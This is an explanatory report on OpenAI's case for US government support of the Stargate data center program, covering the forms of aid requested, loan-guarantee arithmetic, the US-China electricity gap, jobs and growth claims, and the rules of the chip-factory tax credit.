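# OpenAI's case for government support of Stargate and US AI infrastructure

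## Stargate and the kinds of government support in question

Stargate is a program to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced it on January 21, 2025, with SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company. Stargate's stated goal is to invest $500 billion and build 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. One gigawatt is enough to power a mid-sized city such as San Diego, according to the research group Epoch AI.

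In 2025 OpenAI also asked the US government to help with this kind of construction, in its January Economic Blueprint and in an October letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" but soon withdrew the remark. OpenAI denied that it wanted guarantees for its data centers. Whether that denial is accurate depends on the kind of help in question, who would receive it, and who would bear the loss if a project failed.

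### The program and its partners

According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate was to be a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was chairman. Oracle, OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia would build and run the computing system. The partners presented this as private investment, and their plan included no US public money.

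The launch text gave no figure for power. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" that it expected to secure in full by the end of the year. The following April, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gave 2029 as the original deadline and announced that the company had already passed 10 GW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained that "secured" here means signed contracts, and observed that Stargate had become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans. The 10 GW include 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, and Amazon was not among the partners at the launch.

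Far less capacity is running. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI updated on November 1, 2026, puts the flagship eight-building campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts of IT power (the power that reaches the computers, excluding cooling) and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the buildings, with 618 megawatts, and Epoch AI inferred the other two from the pace of construction. Even so, Epoch AI ranks Abilene third by IT power and second by computing capacity among the 99 AI data centers it tracks.

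Six more US campuses were under construction in April 2026, but none had computers running yet. That month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted over 9 GW of planned capacity across all seven campuses, including power for cooling. OpenAI has dropped some plans, including an expansion of Abilene to 2.1 GW, and added larger ones. In August, it agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT capacity in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). The first 0.8 GW should arrive in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

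OpenAI is mostly a tenant at these sites. At Abilene, Crusoe built the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Oracle was also to own the hardware at most of the other campuses, and SoftBank was to own it at the remaining two. OpenAI says that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and run the Ohio data center, and that OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. A subsidy for data centers would therefore often go first to Oracle, SoftBank or a developer, and OpenAI would benefit to the extent that those companies passed the savings on.

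### What the speakers said at the launch

President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House on his first full day back in office, with Son, Oracle chairman Larry Ellison and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman beside him. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman called Stargate "the most important project of this era" and gave his reasons: "for AGI to get built here, to create hundreds of thousands of jobs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Altman then told Trump, "We wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President."

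Ellison and Son praised Trump in similar terms. Ellison said that the project would be "simply impossible" without Trump, and moments later that the first data centers were already under construction. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing at Abilene to May 2024, five months before the election. The compliments therefore do not explain how Stargate began. They make more sense as a statement about the hundreds of billions of dollars still to come, for which the partners would need permits and power on a large scale, and a friendly administration could make those easier to get.

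OpenAI projects that the Ohio campus will create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. At that ratio, 10 GW would employ about 3,000 people once finished, so the claim of "hundreds of thousands" of jobs can only be right if it counts builders, suppliers and the wider industry that Altman hoped would follow. Daniel Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, cites a 2017 US Chamber of Commerce estimate that shows a similar drop, from 1,688 local jobs during construction of a typical large data center to 157 a year afterward.

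Trump promised the companies speed, land and power, but he did not offer federal money. "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," he said, adding that they would need a great deal of electricity and could generate it at their own sites. When a reporter asked whether he would rescind President Biden's order opening federal land to data centers, he said he would keep it.

Hours later Elon Musk, then a close ally of Trump and the owner of a rival AI company, publicly disputed the announcement, saying the partners did not have the money, Deadline reported. They did not have $500 billion in hand, and the launch text had promised only to "begin deploying" the first $100 billion. The companies have since raised funds contract by contract. In November 2026, after selling new shares and bonds, Oracle declared its OpenAI contract fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract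 is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That funding includes vendor financing, or credit from suppliers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*). Oracle's statement covers only its own contract, but it counts against Musk's objection. Oracle's use of bonds and supplier credit also shows why borrowing costs matter so much to everyone involved.

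### Seven forms of support

The table lists seven ways a government can help a project like Stargate, roughly in order of the burden each places on the public. The order is rough because the burden also depends on the size of the support. For example, a generous tax credit for a whole industry can cost more than a guarantee on one loan.

| Form of support | Who pays, and when | Who gains if the project succeeds |
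|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Neighbors, during and after construction, if a shorter review misses some harm; little direct cost to the budget | The developer, which earns revenue sooner |
| Federal land and power | The public, which gives up other uses of them from the start of the lease | The developer and its tenant; the government collects rent or payment for power |
| Purchase commitment | The agency that buys, once the project delivers | The owner, which has a sure customer; the agency gets what it ordered |
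| Tax credit | The Treasury, through lost revenue, usually once the facility opens | The owner, which keeps the profit |
| Loan | The Treasury, which lends at the start and loses whatever the borrower fails to repay | The owner, which keeps the profit; the Treasury gets its money back with interest |
| Loan guarantee | The Treasury, only if the borrower defaults | The borrower, which pays less interest and keeps the profit; the Treasury gets a fee at most |
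| Public ownership | The Treasury, when it builds or buys a stake | Taxpayers, in proportion to their stake |

**Faster permits.** In the October letter, Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked among other things for more "categorical exclusions". These exempt a class of construction from detailed environmental review because it is judged to do no significant harm. The federal government controls only some of the permits a campus needs. In 2026, for instance, Texas paused approvals of gas plants for data centers for two months. In November it cleared 2.6 GW of gas engines for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, as Michael Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter. The developer's earlier permit had covered less than half of what the site needs.

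**Federal land and power.** The Ohio campus will stand partly on land the Department of Energy controls, at a former uranium enrichment plant. A lease of federal land is a subsidy if the rent is below what others would pay. A large new electricity customer may also require new transmission lines, and a utility can spread their cost over all its customers' bills. OpenAI says SB Energy will pay for the lines and grid upgrades in Ohio.

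**Purchase commitments**, which financiers call offtake commitments, are promises to buy a project's output, such as power or computing time, before the project is built. The developer can then borrow against the contract. SB Energy can use OpenAI's lease in Ohio this way, and OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available. A federal agency that made such a commitment could end up owing money for computing time that it no longer needed or could buy for less elsewhere.

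**Tax credits.** A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it invests. The credit at issue is the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit (AMIC), which Congress created in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act for factories that make chips or chip-making equipment. Lehane asked for it to be extended to AI data centers, among other things. The Treasury gives up the revenue whether or not the facility makes a profit. A grant has much the same effect, but the government pays cash.

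Government loans and loan guarantees both lower a project's cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and investors demand for financing it and which rises with the risk they see. With a loan, the government supplies the money, while with a guarantee, a private lender supplies it and the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower does not. Guarantees and reserve funds are both kinds of credit enhancement, meaning anything that makes a debt safer for its lender. People use "backstop" more loosely, for almost any promise to cover losses or supply money if private financing fails, which is one reason the November dispute became so confused.

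**Public ownership.** The government can buy shares in a company, as it has done with the rare-earth producer MP Materials, or build and own a facility outright. This form of support requires the most taxpayer money up front, and it is the only one on the list that gives taxpayers an owner's share of the profits.

### What a loan guarantee costs

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a data center company borrows $10 billion for ten years and repays the principal at the end. On its own credit, it pays 9% interest, or $900 million a year. With a federal guarantee, the lender no longer has to worry about the company's prospects and accepts 6%, or $600 million a year, which saves the company $300 million a year.

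Now suppose that the company has a 10% chance of defaulting, and that a sale of its assets would then recover half of the loan. The expected cost to taxpayers is

10% × 50% × $10 billion = $500 million.

Over ten years the borrower saves $3 billion in interest, six times the expected loss of $500 million. That loss averages $50 million a year, or half a percentage point of interest, but the lender had been charging three extra points. Part of the gap may reflect caution about an unfamiliar kind of project. Much of it compensates the lender for the risk that the loss will come in a slump, when money is scarcest. The guarantee transfers that risk to taxpayers, so $500 million understates what they are giving. Defenders of guarantees reply that a government can bear risk more cheaply than a bank because it can spread a loss over a whole country. This argument is weaker if tax revenue would be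 falling at the same time.

A guarantee is politically attractive because the government pays the lender nothing when it signs and will probably never have to pay. If there is a 10% chance that it will later owe $5 billion, the expected cost is $500 million, but the government will pay either nothing or $5 billion. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 partly corrects for this by requiring agencies to record a guarantee's estimated lifetime cost when they make it. But that figure depends on the estimated chance of default. If officials put the chance at 2%, the recorded cost falls to $100 million, and a new industry has little history against which to check their estimate.

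A guarantor can ask for something in return. In the example, an upfront fee of $500 million would cover the expected loss and still leave the borrower well ahead. Private guarantors bargain this way. Nvidia is supporting the credit of the first 4.25 GW in Ohio. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, relays reports that if OpenAI gave up the lease and SB Energy had to sell, Nvidia would cover any shortfall in the site's value, up to $105 billion. This is a residual value guarantee, a promise that an asset will still be worth a set amount if its tenant stops paying. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy, and the campus will use only Nvidia's AI chips.

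The danger grows when many guarantees depend on the same customer. Ten loans like the one above would total $100 billion, with an expected loss of $5 billion. If the ten borrowers are independent, a few defaults are likely, but it is almost impossible for all ten to default. If all ten rent to a single tenant and fail when it fails, there is a 90% chance that taxpayers lose nothing and a 10% chance that they lose $50 billion. All seven Stargate campuses in Epoch AI's April survey are for OpenAI's use.

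## OpenAI's argument, premise by premise

OpenAI made its case in a September 2024 paper on the economics of data centers, the January 2025 Economic Blueprint, a September 2025 paper on electricity, and the October 2025 letter to OSTP. In its strongest form, the case has four premises: the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, and infrastructure determines who leads; electricity is the main constraint on American construction; the benefits of building spread well beyond the companies that build; and private investors may not pay for as much as the country needs. If all four hold, the public has a good reason to bear part of the cost.

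### Premise 1: the US must lead, and infrastructure decides who leads

In OpenAI's *AI in America*, the full text of the Blueprint, Lehane described AI as "too powerful a technology to be led and shaped by autocrats". OpenAI moves from this to construction by arguing that better AI needs more computing, which needs chips and power. Its rival Anthropic reasons the same way. Anthropic found that models improve predictably with the computing and energy used to train them, and expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Both companies want cheap power, but the claim that better AI needs more computing is well supported, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also credits growth in computing with much of AI's progress so far.

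OpenAI also warned that global funds had an estimated $175 billion waiting for AI projects, and that the money would go to projects backed by China if the US did not attract it. The figure first appeared four months earlier in OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), but there OpenAI described the total as "global infrastructure funds waiting to be committed". According to a footnote in that paper, OpenAI had added up infrastructure funds that invest in energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities, using search criteria that did not concern AI.

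OpenAI also wrote in 2024 that there was "no third option" besides American and Chinese projects, but a fund of this kind could instead buy a Spanish wind farm or a Brazilian phone network. Even losing all $175 billion would hardly have settled who leads in AI, since the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

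The Blueprint compares AI to cars. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 limited cars to 4 miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a flag, and OpenAI says this stunted the British car industry. In the United States, in its account, officials welcomed the car, states paid for better roads, and the federal government created a national highway system. But Parliament wrote the act for steam engines, two decades before the first gasoline car, and exempted light vehicles in 1896. Congress didn't fund the interstate highways until 1956, when American companies had dominated car making for decades.

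The history of the car is a fair argument for faster permits and new power lines, but a weak one for aid to the owners of particular data centers. Repealing a bad rule costs the Treasury little, and every carmaker's customers can use a highway. A guarantee on one carmaker's debts would put public money at risk to help a single company.

In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to the idea of a race. He quoted OpenAI's head of information security, who had called AI "the ultimate race", and he accused the company of jingoism. He also complained that the Blueprint's opening pages ignore the possibility that AI could do harm. That goes a little too far, since OpenAI does discuss criminals and terrorists misusing its models. But it wrote nothing there about the catastrophe Mowshowitz has in mind, in which AI kills everyone. If racing makes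 that catastrophe more likely, moving faster brings danger as well as benefits, even for the country that wins. A defender of OpenAI could answer that a Chinese lead would carry the same danger under a less accountable government. That answer holds only as long as the two countries cannot agree to slow down together.

One of Mowshowitz's readers replied that OpenAI was writing for policymakers and critics should judge the proposals and ignore the tone. Mowshowitz was much milder about the proposals themselves, and agreed with most of them, particularly those on electricity.

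### Premise 2: power is the bottleneck

Lehane told OSTP that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 while the US added 51 GW, and he asked the government to set a target of 100 GW a year. OpenAI's September paper, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), calls the difference between the two countries' additions the "Electron Gap". According to the paper, China's 2024 addition equaled a third of all US capacity, and China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction while the US had none.

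Capacity is the most that a plant can produce at one moment. Solar farms produce nothing at night and wind farms produce little in calm weather, so their average output is far below their capacity. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). The same report implies that about 355 GW of the 429 GW China added in 2024 was wind and solar.

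That discount applies to the US as well, because American developers are also building mostly solar. The table applies it to both countries for 2025. The Chinese figures come from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), with the total inferred from the growth in China's overall capacity. The American figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), except for the wind figure, which North American Clean Energy reported. The percentages are round-number assumptions about the average share of its capacity that each kind of plant produces.

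| 2025 additions | China, capacity | US, capacity | Assumed average output (China / US) | China, average | US, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 27 GW | 15% / 25% | 47 GW | 7 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 6 GW | 25% / 35% | 30 GW | 2 GW |
| Batteries | not counted | 15 GW | 0% | – | 0 GW |
| Other plants | 105 GW | 5 GW | 50% / 50% | 53 GW | 2.5 GW |
| **Total** | **539 GW** | **53 GW** | | **about 130 GW** | **about 11 GW** |

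The Electron Gap is real, with China leading the United States by about 10 to 1 in capacity and 11 to 1 in average output. The American total includes batteries, which store electricity but generate none. Without them the capacity ratio would be 14 to 1, so counting the low output of solar and wind narrows the gap by about a fifth, to 11 to 1. For 2024, even if every non-solar American gigawatt came from an ordinary plant running half the time, China would still lead by more than 5 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 in OpenAI's figures.

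The gap is also large for plants that can run at any hour. China's thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew by 6% in 2025 to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). That is an increase of about 85 GW. In the US, new gas capacity barely exceeded the coal and oil capacity that closed, and Electrek (2026) put the net gain in fossil and nuclear capacity at 0.8 GW.

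The discount is a bigger problem for the target of 100 GW a year. The EIA reports that developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026, so the US may come close to OpenAI's target without a new national program. But 93% of that would be solar, batteries and wind, and on the assumptions in the table, the 86 GW would produce an average of about 18 GW. Lehane did not specify which kinds of plant should count, and a target stated only in capacity encourages developers to build whichever kind is quickest.

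The amount of power a country can spare matters most for AI. Rui Ma, who toured China's AI hubs in 2025, relays an estimate by the bank Macquarie that through 2030, China's AI industry will need only 1–5% of the power the country added in the past five years, compared with 50–70% for the US. After the tour, Ma wrote that "everywhere we went, people treated energy availability as a given" (Roytburg, 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*).

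Rabobank, a Dutch bank, expects American data centers to need roughly another 300 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of 34 GW. Two years of building power plants at the 2026 pace would cover that if no plants closed and nobody else used more electricity. Those conditions will not hold, but the calculation suggests that the total national power supply is only part of the difficulty. The rest is location and timing. Rabobank says a grid connection takes 36 to 84 months, while a data center takes 12 to 24 months to build.

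Analysts disagree about whether this makes power *the* bottleneck. *The Rise of “Watt's Law”*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls power the "significant binding constraint on AI progress". Epoch AI published a piece in December 2025, listed in its *AI energy use*, on why power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Developers have bypassed the grid by generating power on site, usually from gas. SemiAnalysis found that twelve suppliers have each won orders for more than 400 megawatts of such equipment for American data centers, although the power often costs much more than grid power.

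AI companies can afford to pay more for power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Running a gigawatt for a year takes about 8.8 million megawatt-hours, which would cost $525 million at an assumed $60 each. If on-site power cost twice as much, the owner would pay another $525 million a year, or about 1% of the construction cost. High power prices will therefore rarely stop such a project, but delays in getting power may, because the chips lose value while they sit unused.

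Plentiful electricity has not put China ahead either. OpenAI ranked China second to the US in computing capacity in 2024, and two years later the Carnegie Endowment found that the US still dominated construction. So far, access to advanced chips and capital has mattered more than electricity.

### Premise 3: the benefits spread beyond the company

**Growth.** Citing an internal OpenAI analysis, Lehane wrote that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP over three years. The letter does not explain the method or make clear whether the 5% is the increase in GDP by the third year or the sum of the gains over all three years.

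American GDP is about $33 trillion, so $1 trillion over three years is about 1% of GDP a year. The spending itself can raise output by no more than that, and by less once imported chips are subtracted. The missing method must account for the other four percentage points, which would have to come from workers and suppliers spending their earnings, or from people becoming more productive by using AI.

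OpenAI did publish a method for its 2024 estimates, which are much lower. It used IMPLAN, a commercial model that traces how spending in one industry affects others, to study a 5 GW campus costing $100 billion. Construction would add $5.6 billion to $7.1 billion to the host state's GDP, depending on the state. Operation would add $16 billion to $20 billion a year, assuming the campus earns $40 billion annually. Ten such campuses would cost $1 trillion. Even if all ten ran for three full years, construction and operation together would add at most about 2% of one year's national GDP.

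The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, because the 2024 model counted effects only within one state and left out new power plants, chip factories and most of what AI's users gain. Those gains could be very large, but a hospital in Ohio benefits as much from a model running in Norway as from one in Texas. The gains are therefore an argument for computing in general, not for subsidizing it in the US.

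Independent figures for the size of the boom are easier to find than estimates of what it adds to growth. The Carnegie Endowment says this year's $670 billion equals about 2% of GDP, but that figure measures spending, including spending on imports. If OpenAI's ratio held at that rate of spending, AI construction would add more than three percentage points to annual growth in an economy that usually grows by about 2% a year.

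**Jobs.** OpenAI commissioned a separate analysis of its building plans but did not name who did it or publish the method. Lehane reported that the plans would require, over five years, an estimated 20% of the existing workforce in skilled trades "such as specialized electricians and mechanics". OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), published the same day as the letter, instead put the figure at 20% of the country's whole skilled trades workforce. The builders' association GBCA later described it as a need for 20% more tradespeople than now exist.

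CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* includes a model that allows a rough check. It assumes five person-years of work for each megawatt of data center and six for each megawatt of power plant. For 10 GW of each, that comes to 110,000 person-years, or 22,000 workers at any one time over five years. Electricians would put in about 9,000 person-years on the data centers, or 1,800 electricians at a time, out of roughly 800,000 nationwide. OpenAI's plans may extend beyond 10 GW, but even several times these numbers would fall far short of 20%. The claim could be true of a few narrow specialties, but it cannot be true of the skilled trades as a whole.

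CSIS expects AI construction nationwide to require 63,000 to 140,000 more skilled workers by 2030. It considers this a serious shortage because apprenticeships take four to five years and many tradespeople are close to retirement. A shortage weakens the case for counting the jobs as a public benefit. Models like IMPLAN assume that workers are available. If they are already busy, data center developers hire them away from housing or hospital projects, which then cost more to build, though the workers still gain through higher wages.

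In 2024, OpenAI assumed that a campus would provide 800 permanent jobs per gigawatt once open, more than twice the ratio in its Ohio projection. The "hundreds of thousands of permanent, high-wage roles" in its September 2025 paper depend on new factories and power plants across the economy, most of which OpenAI would not own.

**Electricity bills.** In the same paper, OpenAI wrote that modernizing the grid quickly would lower costs for households. It could, because a grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer that pays its share leaves less for everyone else to pay. OpenAI also promised to cut its use at peak times, which would reduce the number of plants and lines that utilities have to build. But bills rise if data centers bid up the price of scarce power, or if a utility builds for a campus that never opens and charges its other customers. In Ohio, data centers raised a typical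 household's bill by at least $15 in the summer of 2025, according to a passage, apparently from Fortune, that the Reddit user KeepItASecretok (2025) reposted. The passage does not explain the estimate, which covers only one state and one summer and so cannot show the effect on bills nationally.

In November 2026, voters rejected data centers almost everywhere the issue came up, and two days later OpenAI pledged to cover its power costs and post financial guarantees of its own (Gioino, 2026, *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*). The power pledge covers future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). OpenAI is a tenant at most Stargate sites, so the pledge would not apply to them.

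### Premise 4: private markets alone may not pay for enough

OpenAI wrote in the Blueprint that "private markets alone may not be enough" to pay for the infrastructure AI needs. Nine months later, Lehane told OSTP that Stargate had nearly 7 GW and over $400 billion of investment planned for the next three years, and that it would secure the full $500 billion "ahead of schedule". If both statements are about data centers, they are hard to reconcile. The first also fits poorly with the Blueprint's own figure of $175 billion waiting for projects, since investors with that much available are not short of money.

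OpenAI could fairly reply that planned investment has not yet been spent, and that one company can reach its goal while the country as a whole builds too little. In the letter, Lehane also complained less about money for data centers than about the equipment they need. Lead times for critical equipment often exceed two years, he wrote, so even a developer with plenty of cash has to wait.

Later evidence suggests that lenders are willing to lend. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of private debt behind the program, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. Suppliers made much of this borrowing possible. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, the largest portion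 of which pays 5.75% interest. Lenders provided another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, at 8.5%. The promise was worth at most the 2.75-percentage-point difference to lenders, because the cheaper debt is also repaid first.

The Information reported the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck, alongside a panel of executives from three companies that sell computing. Those companies are smaller and borrow heavily, so capital may well be the main bottleneck for them. At Huang's price, building the 156 GW that the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030 would cost more than $7 trillion worldwide, and nobody knows whether lenders would lend that much. OpenAI does not appear to be waiting for government help. Its chief financial officer said after the midterms that it would go ahead with its expansion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion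 Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

Even if private investors would build less than the country needs, a subsidy helps only if it leads to building that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose companies would build 10 GW on their own at $50 billion per gigawatt, and the government offers to pay 10% of the cost of all new capacity. If they then build 11 GW, the government pays 10% of $550 billion, or $55 billion, for one extra gigawatt that it could have bought outright for $50 billion. If they build 15 GW, it pays $75 billion for five extra gigawatts, or $15 billion each. In both cases, most of the money goes to capacity that would have been built anyway, where it only raises the owners' profit or lowers their tenants' rent.

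The better result requires many projects that are just short of profitable, so that a small saving makes them worth building. It also requires enough chips, power equipment and electricians to build them. Otherwise, subsidized developers bid against one another for the same transformers, and the subsidy ends up with the sellers. OpenAI's second and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because the more tightly power limits construction, the less a subsidy for data centers can add. On-site generation loosens the limit somewhat by letting developers rely less on the grid, but they are already buying it at their own expense.

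The argument is much stronger for the companies that make the scarce equipment. A transformer manufacturer with a two-year backlog might still refuse to build a factory, because it could take a decade to pay for itself and the AI boom might not last that long. In the lowest of the three scenarios in CSIS's labor study, investment peaks in 2025 and then falls, as it did after the dot-com boom. If the government promised to cover part of that risk, the manufacturer could build a factory that private investors would not have paid for, and utilities with no AI customers could buy transformers from it too.

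## The purchase commitments, loans and tax credits OpenAI requested

OpenAI asked for federal financial help three times in 2025. Some of the money would have gone to data center owners and some to the manufacturers and power companies that supply them.

| Date and document | Support requested | Intended recipient |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Economic Blueprint | "Federal backstops" through purchase commitments and credit enhancements | "AI public works", such as new power sources for data centers |
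| March 13, 2025, letter to OSTP | Government purchases and guarantees, tax credits, loans, a government investment fund | Builders of AI infrastructure, including data centers |
| October 27, 2025, letter to OSTP | A wider AMIC | Chip suppliers, makers of grid parts and AI servers, owners of AI data centers |
| Same letter | Grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees | Manufacturers of grid equipment, metals and chip inputs |
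| Same letter | Federal loans and grants | Builders of transmission lines |
| Same letter | A strategic reserve of raw materials | Producers of copper, aluminum, rare earths and chip materials |

### Purchases and guarantees

"Public works" usually means dams, roads and other things a government owns, but in the Blueprint, OpenAI did not say who would own AI public works. Its one example was energy for data centers, and it wanted the results treated as "strategic national assets". But it justified the backstops by citing the cost of AI infrastructure in general, so a reader could take the proposal to cover data centers as well as power plants.

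The March letter is clearer about data centers. Lehane (2025) wrote that building them takes a great deal of capital, "particularly for newcomers" competing with the big cloud companies. He then listed ways to get enough capital to AI infrastructure, describing them as solutions the Trump administration had already proposed. One was "government offtake and guarantees". He may have meant guaranteed purchases rather than guaranteed loans, since he said these would show markets that there would be demand for American AI. But his next item was tax credits, loans and "other vehicles" for credit enhancement, which would include loan guarantees.

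Lehane said the purpose of government purchases was both to supply agencies with the computing they need and to reassure investors. Supplying agencies is ordinary procurement, but buying to reassure investors can lead an agency to buy more than it needs. In 2024, OpenAI assumed that a 5 GW campus would earn $40 billion a year, or $8 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a ten-year commitment to buy one gigawatt's output would cost $80 billion. If agencies used only half of it and could not resell the rest, they would waste $40 billion.

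Falling prices add to the risk. In the same letter, Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold every 12 months. Part of that drop comes from better models, which an agency could run on the capacity it had already bought. But if hardware got cheaper, the agency would still pay the old price. A contract that followed the market price would protect the agency but give the developer's lenders less certainty, and giving them certainty was one reason for the commitment.

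In October Lehane proposed a narrower project, a "Classified Stargate" of secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. He wrote that the government was already short of AI chips in its classified systems. Private investors would supply capital "alongside government partners", but he did not specify how much each side would pay or who would own the buildings.

### How the chip-factory credit works

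The AMIC is the most concrete of the October requests because Congress has already written its rules, in section 48D of the tax code (reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§48D Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*). The credit goes to a company that invests in a facility whose "primary purpose" is making chips or chip-making equipment. The building and machines count if they are essential to production. Offices do not count, and neither does land, because only property that loses value with use is eligible.

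*Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024), issued by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), defines chipmaking as producing wafers, putting circuits on them, or packaging the result. A facility meets the credit's manufacturing test if this work accounts for more than half of its output, measured by cost, revenue or units. The IRS refused requests to include chip-design centers, research laboratories that make no chips, and plants that make polysilicon, the raw material of most wafers.

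The credit began at 25% of eligible spending. In July 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for property that enters service after December 31, 2025, regardless of when construction began. A $10 billion factory that opened in December 2025 would therefore earn $2.5 billion, and an identical one that opened a month later would earn $3.5 billion, even if both companies had decided to build long before the increase.

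To collect the credit, the owner first registers the property with the IRS and gets a registration number. It then elects on its tax return to treat the credit as tax already paid, according to the IRS's *Elective Payment of Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* (2024). If the credit is larger than the tax bill, the Treasury pays the difference in cash. A company that owes $1 billion and has earned a $3.5 billion credit pays nothing and receives $2.5 billion. Even a company that is losing money can collect the full amount, whereas an ordinary tax credit does little for a company with no profits to tax. Owners normally wait to claim the credit until the property is in service, though on long projects they can elect to claim it as they spend.

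The government can take back the credit in two situations. If the facility stops being mainly a chip factory within five years, the owner must return some or all of the credit. The owner must return all of it if, within ten years, it undertakes a major expansion of its chip manufacturing in China or another "country of concern", with an exception for certain older kinds of chip. An owner that abandons the expansion within 45 days of an official notice does not have to repay.

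The credit also covers only property whose construction begins by December 31, 2026, although the property can enter service years later. In October 2025 Lehane praised the administration for "extending" the credit, but the law that raised its rate left the deadline unchanged, as Leddy points out in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*.

### The credit in Congress

Congress had not extended or widened the credit by late November 2026. On November 19, Senators John Cornyn (R-Texas) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) introduced a bill to move the deadline back five years. It went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to 박 (2026) in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. The committee's senior Republican and senior Democrat had jointly called for an extension in August, so the idea has influential support, but only weeks remained before the deadline.

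Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, wants the credit to last until 2032. He argues that choosing a site, getting permits and building a factory take years, so companies deciding where to build care more about how long the credit lasts than about a temporary increase in its rate.

Other bills would widen the credit only within the chip industry. One would cover materials for making chips, and another would confirm that factories in space qualify. The House version of the materials bill would also move the deadline to the end of 2031. It covers process chemicals and cleaning agents but excludes generic materials used mostly outside the industry, according to a summary by CongressDocket. A similar rule would exclude most of the materials in a transformer, and none of these proposals would cover a data center.

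Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the credit a data center subsidy and urges Congress to let it expire. Any such subsidy is indirect, since the chip maker collects the money and data centers gain only if they get more or cheaper chips. Lehane's proposal would pay data center owners directly.

### What adding data centers would involve

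A data center doesn't make chips, so it fails the primary-purpose test however generously the IRS measures output. The agency can settle borderline cases such as polysilicon, but it cannot extend a chip-manufacturing credit to facilities that only use chips. Lehane accepted this when he asked OSTP to "work with Congress". Congress would have to change the definition and extend the deadline for starting construction, or a data center begun in 2027 would still not qualify.

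Companies other than OpenAI would often claim the tax credit. Under the present rules, it goes to whoever builds or buys the property and puts it into service, and two companies at one site can each claim it for their own property. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on a building, a cloud company fills it with $7 billion of chips and servers, and OpenAI rents the data center. If all of this qualified at 35%, the developer would claim $1.05 billion and the cloud company $2.45 billion. At Abilene, Crusoe is the developer and Oracle is the cloud company.

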